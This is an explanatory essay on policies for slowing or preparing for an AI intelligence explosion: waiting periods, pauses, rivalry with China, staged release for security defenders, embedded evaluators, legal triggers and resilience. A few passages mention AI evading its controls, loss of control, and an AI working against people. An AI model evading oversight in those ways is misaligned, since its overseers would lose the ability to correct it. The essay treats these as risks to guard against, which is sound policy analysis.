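Requiring a wait in every turn of the loop that drives an intelligence explosion sets a minimum length for each turn, which rules out a vertical rise. If the first turn takes twelve months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, any number of turns fits into 24 months. If every turn must also include a two-month wait, ten turns take about 44 months and a hundred take over 18 years.

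In practice, a waiting period slows progress less, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model while they wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Lifland (2026) gives that group's own estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

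| Measure | Lifland: AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland: AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for each model | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

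The estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of forecasting models, so an error in those models would affect both. Lifland also says the figures for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a company could avoid the wait by keeping each improvement to 15 per cent, five such improvements would double a model's capability without any wait.

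A delay of 126 days is far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. At the same ratio of 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the ratio was lower for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day wait, where it was 2.6. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's initial length.

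Four extra months would make little difference to institutions that take years to pass a law or write a major rule. Lengthening a two-year transition by 126 days would reduce the peak gap for an institution with a five-year adjustment half-life only from 87 to 85 per cent. The extra time would be more useful for work that takes weeks, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour, fixing urgent security flaws or carrying out an existing emergency plan.

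The proposal could also give the public two or three months' experience with a model before that model helps to build its successor, a benefit the proposal's critics have mostly overlooked. As Amodei words it, the wait restricts only the use of a model to improve later models, so a company could sell a sufficiently safe model to customers while it waited.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had dipped below the offer price a week before the announcement.

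The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise "lame". He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

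Häggström's comparison is persuasive if the edge is close and nobody can see it coming. Slowing down makes more sense if the driver can use the extra seconds to see further, as Amodei believes researchers can. A 14-day wait gives researchers very little time to investigate, but it lets the company practise a procedure it may later need for much longer.

### Whether a pause would store up a larger jump

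Pausing AI development altogether could create the sudden jump it was meant to prevent. Suppose a government bans large training runs for a year, but companies go on buying chips and improving their methods. According to Forethought, the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better methods made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. If both trends continued during the ban, the first training run afterwards could be 13.5 times as large, in effect, as the last one before it. Without the ban, a company that trained a new model every three months would have spread that growth over four runs, each about 1.9 times as large as the one before.

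Anthropic's recent decisions show how much a company can catch up after a pause. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued its other research. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks the true delay will be slightly longer. On that estimate, Anthropic will make up about 95 per cent of the lost time.

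A waiting period for every new model delays superintelligence by more than the length of one wait, because companies have to wait again each time. The risk that progress builds up during a pause and then arrives all at once depends on what the pause covers. A pause in releases alone is the worst case for the public, because companies keep improving their internal models at full speed. A pause in training still lets chips and methods accumulate. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which would also slow the improvement of methods.

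Companies could still stockpile chips under such a cap and start using them when the government lifted it. The government could reduce the resulting jump in computing by raising the cap in steps. If it allowed research computing to double every three months, for example, a company with enough chips for 16 times its old allowance would need a year to bring them all into use. Chan and colleagues suggest the more direct method of limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period.

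The objection is therefore a good reason to plan the end of a pause before starting one, but a weaker reason never to pause, because preparations accumulate as well. A country that spent the year strengthening its hospitals and repairing its software could be safer at the end, even if it then faced a larger jump, though it would be worse off if it had spent the year arguing.

### Rivals who may not wait

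A company or country that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to keep racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race.

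Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If that lead is nine months, a waiting period that delayed American companies by four months would leave them five months ahead, but a two-year slowdown would put them fifteen months behind unless China slowed down too. Someone who shares Lifland's estimate therefore has to favour an agreement with China, however difficult it would be to reach.

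A government could also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. Amodei wants to keep American export controls on advanced chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But export controls may make an agreement harder to negotiate, and a country that feared losing the race for good might attack before it lost. Chan and colleagues recommend starting now to develop ways to check compliance, so that lack of trust doesn't rule out an agreement later. The two governments have taken one modest step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

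American companies have the same problem among themselves. Each might be glad to wait 60 days if the others did, but a company that waited alone could lose customers and staff. Amodei says only a law can guarantee that everyone complies. He also says some kinds of coordination need government support, because companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law.

### A head start for defenders

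Staged release gives some people time to prepare before others have the same tool. Its most important test has been in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It found some that people had missed for decades. Anthropic gave access only to a few dozen organisations that make or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers obtained a comparable model.

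Such a head start helps more if defenders can quickly repair the flaws they find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the model finds 100 a week, or 800 in eight weeks. If the program's maintainers can repair 100 a week, attackers who arrive in the ninth week have 200 flaws left to exploit. If the maintainers can repair only 20 a week, attackers have 840, and the maintainers must keep secret the 640 they have found but not repaired. Users then have to install the repairs, which in a hospital may mean taking equipment out of service.

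Anthropic's delay in training freed staff for security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. That total doesn't separate serious issues from minor ones. Few other organisations have Anthropic's models and engineers, so a town council with the same six weeks would probably have fixed far fewer.

AI-assisted attacks nevertheless rose from September 2026. The rise alone doesn't show that staged release failed, because attacks might have risen more without it. If defenders had fixed four-fifths of the vulnerabilities while cheap AI tools let criminals attempt ten times as many attacks, successful attacks would have doubled instead of increasing tenfold. Attackers may also have used other companies' models, which Anthropic did not control.

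A better test would compare organisations that had early access with similar ones that did not. It would also help to know how many of the successful attacks exploited flaws that already had a fix. If most did, defenders needed help installing fixes more than they needed a longer head start. The rise in attacks does show that a head start for a few dozen organisations was not enough to prevent it.

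Cryptography has had a more encouraging case. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. They learned of the weakness before anyone could exploit it, which matters a great deal because organisations can take years to replace the encryption in all their products.

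Staged release would help less against an engineered virus, because defenders would still have to wait for a vaccine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A head start also requires someone outside the company to learn what its new model can do. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which measurements a company must report. They suggest standard reports on how much research AI does and how quickly methods are improving. Governments would also learn who oversees the AI systems, what incidents have occurred, and how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Economists need the spending breakdown to estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

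Reports can omit things that a person on site would notice. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, similar to what some bank supervisors already have at banks. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.

One useful warning has already come from the evaluation group METR, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help, according to The Straits Times. A government that knew this could conclude that preparations planned for the next two years might have to be finished in one.

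OpenAI started a similar trial in the same month. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules about conflicts of interest and publication.

All of this is voluntary, so a company that disliked what evaluators found could narrow their access or end the arrangement, and it would be most tempted to do so when a warning mattered most. Chan and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the American regulator bases inspectors at the plants. Operators can't dismiss these inspectors because the government employs them.

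Even a good inspector needs a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain large training runs. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complications. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but expects bitter arguments over individual decisions because the science of AI risk is immature. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, though it would be a cruder standard.

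On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. In a commentary with the same title, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair if companies can raise the threshold whenever they reach it, but less so if an outside body sets the threshold and can refuse to move it.

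### What governments have required so far

The American government has relied mainly on companies' promises. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. On 29 September 2026 the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves that also encourages embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

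Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But slowness isn't the only obstacle to a law, because some officials don't think one is needed. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

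Sacks also calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suited them and hurt their competitors. If audits and evaluators cost $30 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $60 million in revenue would spend half. Sacks is particularly worried about the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use.

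This is a strong objection to making every developer follow the same rules. It is weaker if the rules apply only to the most capable systems, as Chan and colleagues suggest for the stricter reporting and auditing requirements. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would not hold back most start-ups and might help them catch up. However, safety advocates warn that small models can also be dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. A high threshold protects competition but leaves other laws to address that danger.

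Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could also let a government deliberately favour one company by slowing all the others. Amodei wants decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they can't be arbitrary or secret. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

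### Plans that take effect without a new decision

If a transition came without warning and nobody could slow it, people would have to rely on preparations they had already made. Chan and colleagues recommend making plans in advance and activating them as evidence appears. They want emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI, and exercises in which officials practise responding to an intelligence explosion. They also suggest working out with data centres how to pause specific AI research without shutting down everything else. If engineers left this until an emergency, they might find that the same computers were also running a hospital's records.

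A legal trigger can put a policy into effect without waiting for a legislature to act. Under American unemployment insurance, for example, a state must pay up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5 per cent and is at least 20 per cent above its average for the same period in the previous two years.

That trigger, though sensible, could also fail in an unfamiliar crisis. Suppose AI pushed the unemployment rate from 4 to 8 per cent and it stayed there. After two years, 8 per cent would no longer be above the recent average, so the trigger would switch off even though just as many people were out of work. A trigger for AI should probably measure the level of hardship as well as how fast it is rising.

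Emergency powers need limits as well as triggers. A law might let a regulator halt a training run for 30 days if evaluators found that a model had evaded its controls, and require a court to approve any extension. The regulator could then act immediately, but couldn't keep the power indefinitely by declaring that the emergency was continuing.

### What people can leave to later AI

Governments can't prepare for everything, and some preparation would be wasted if AI could soon do it better. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, examine which problems people can safely leave until more capable AI can help. A well-designed superintelligence might solve many of them, but some will arrive before it does, and some can be solved only before then.

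One thought experiment illustrates the difficulty by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In this version, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the participants would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

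If everything had sped up equally, the same history would have happened faster. The danger comes from the things that don't speed up, such as human thinking and how often institutions meet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to keeping technology at its real pace but having everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Superintelligent advisers could help people make better use of that time, but they could not help with a weapon that appeared before they did. That makes defences against engineered diseases a bad thing to postpone. People might need protective equipment a year before an AI can design an excellent vaccine.

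Agreements to share power also have to come early, for a different reason. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner will control resources worth 100 while the loser gets nothing. A cautious government might prefer a guaranteed 45 to that gamble. But once a country has won, keeping the agreement means giving up 55 and gaining no security in return. The agreement is therefore easiest to make before either side knows who will win. Both would also need a way to enforce it afterwards, which is much harder than signing it.

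People can leave other problems until later if waiting doesn't close off any options. A society might eventually need detailed rules for owning resources in space, and a wise AI could help write them. But if the first company to reach those resources could claim them, there would be little left to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend starting early on the legal framework for such claims, and on the rights of digital beings. A temporary ban on permanent claims would let later generations decide the detailed rules.

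They also want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI, and to build and test AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before they need them.

### Resilience to an unknown change

Some preparations don't depend on predicting what AI will do. A hospital that can work on paper for three days is better protected against an AI-driven attack, an ordinary software failure or a power cut. If computers fail every few years anyway, the hospital benefits from this preparation even if no sudden transition comes. Such preparations are easier to justify than a system built for one particular AI disaster, and the public is less likely to regard them as a false alarm.

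OpenAI has increasingly presented wide access to AI as a form of resilience. Its *built for broad benefit* argues that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed, so that more of the world can help build a "resilience ecosystem". Wide access lets more people find flaws, check what governments are doing and develop defences. It also gives attackers better tools, so it helps most where defenders can respond as fast as attackers can strike. Chan and colleagues want citizens' groups to have timely access to systems that can detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. They also want more funding for medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks.

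Resilience offers limited protection against an AI system that is far more capable than people and is working against them. Paper records can keep a hospital running while engineers restore its computers, but this plan depends on the engineers eventually regaining control. If they couldn't, the records would give the hospital only three more days. The most important preparations against such a system are those that stop developers from building or running it before they know how to control it.
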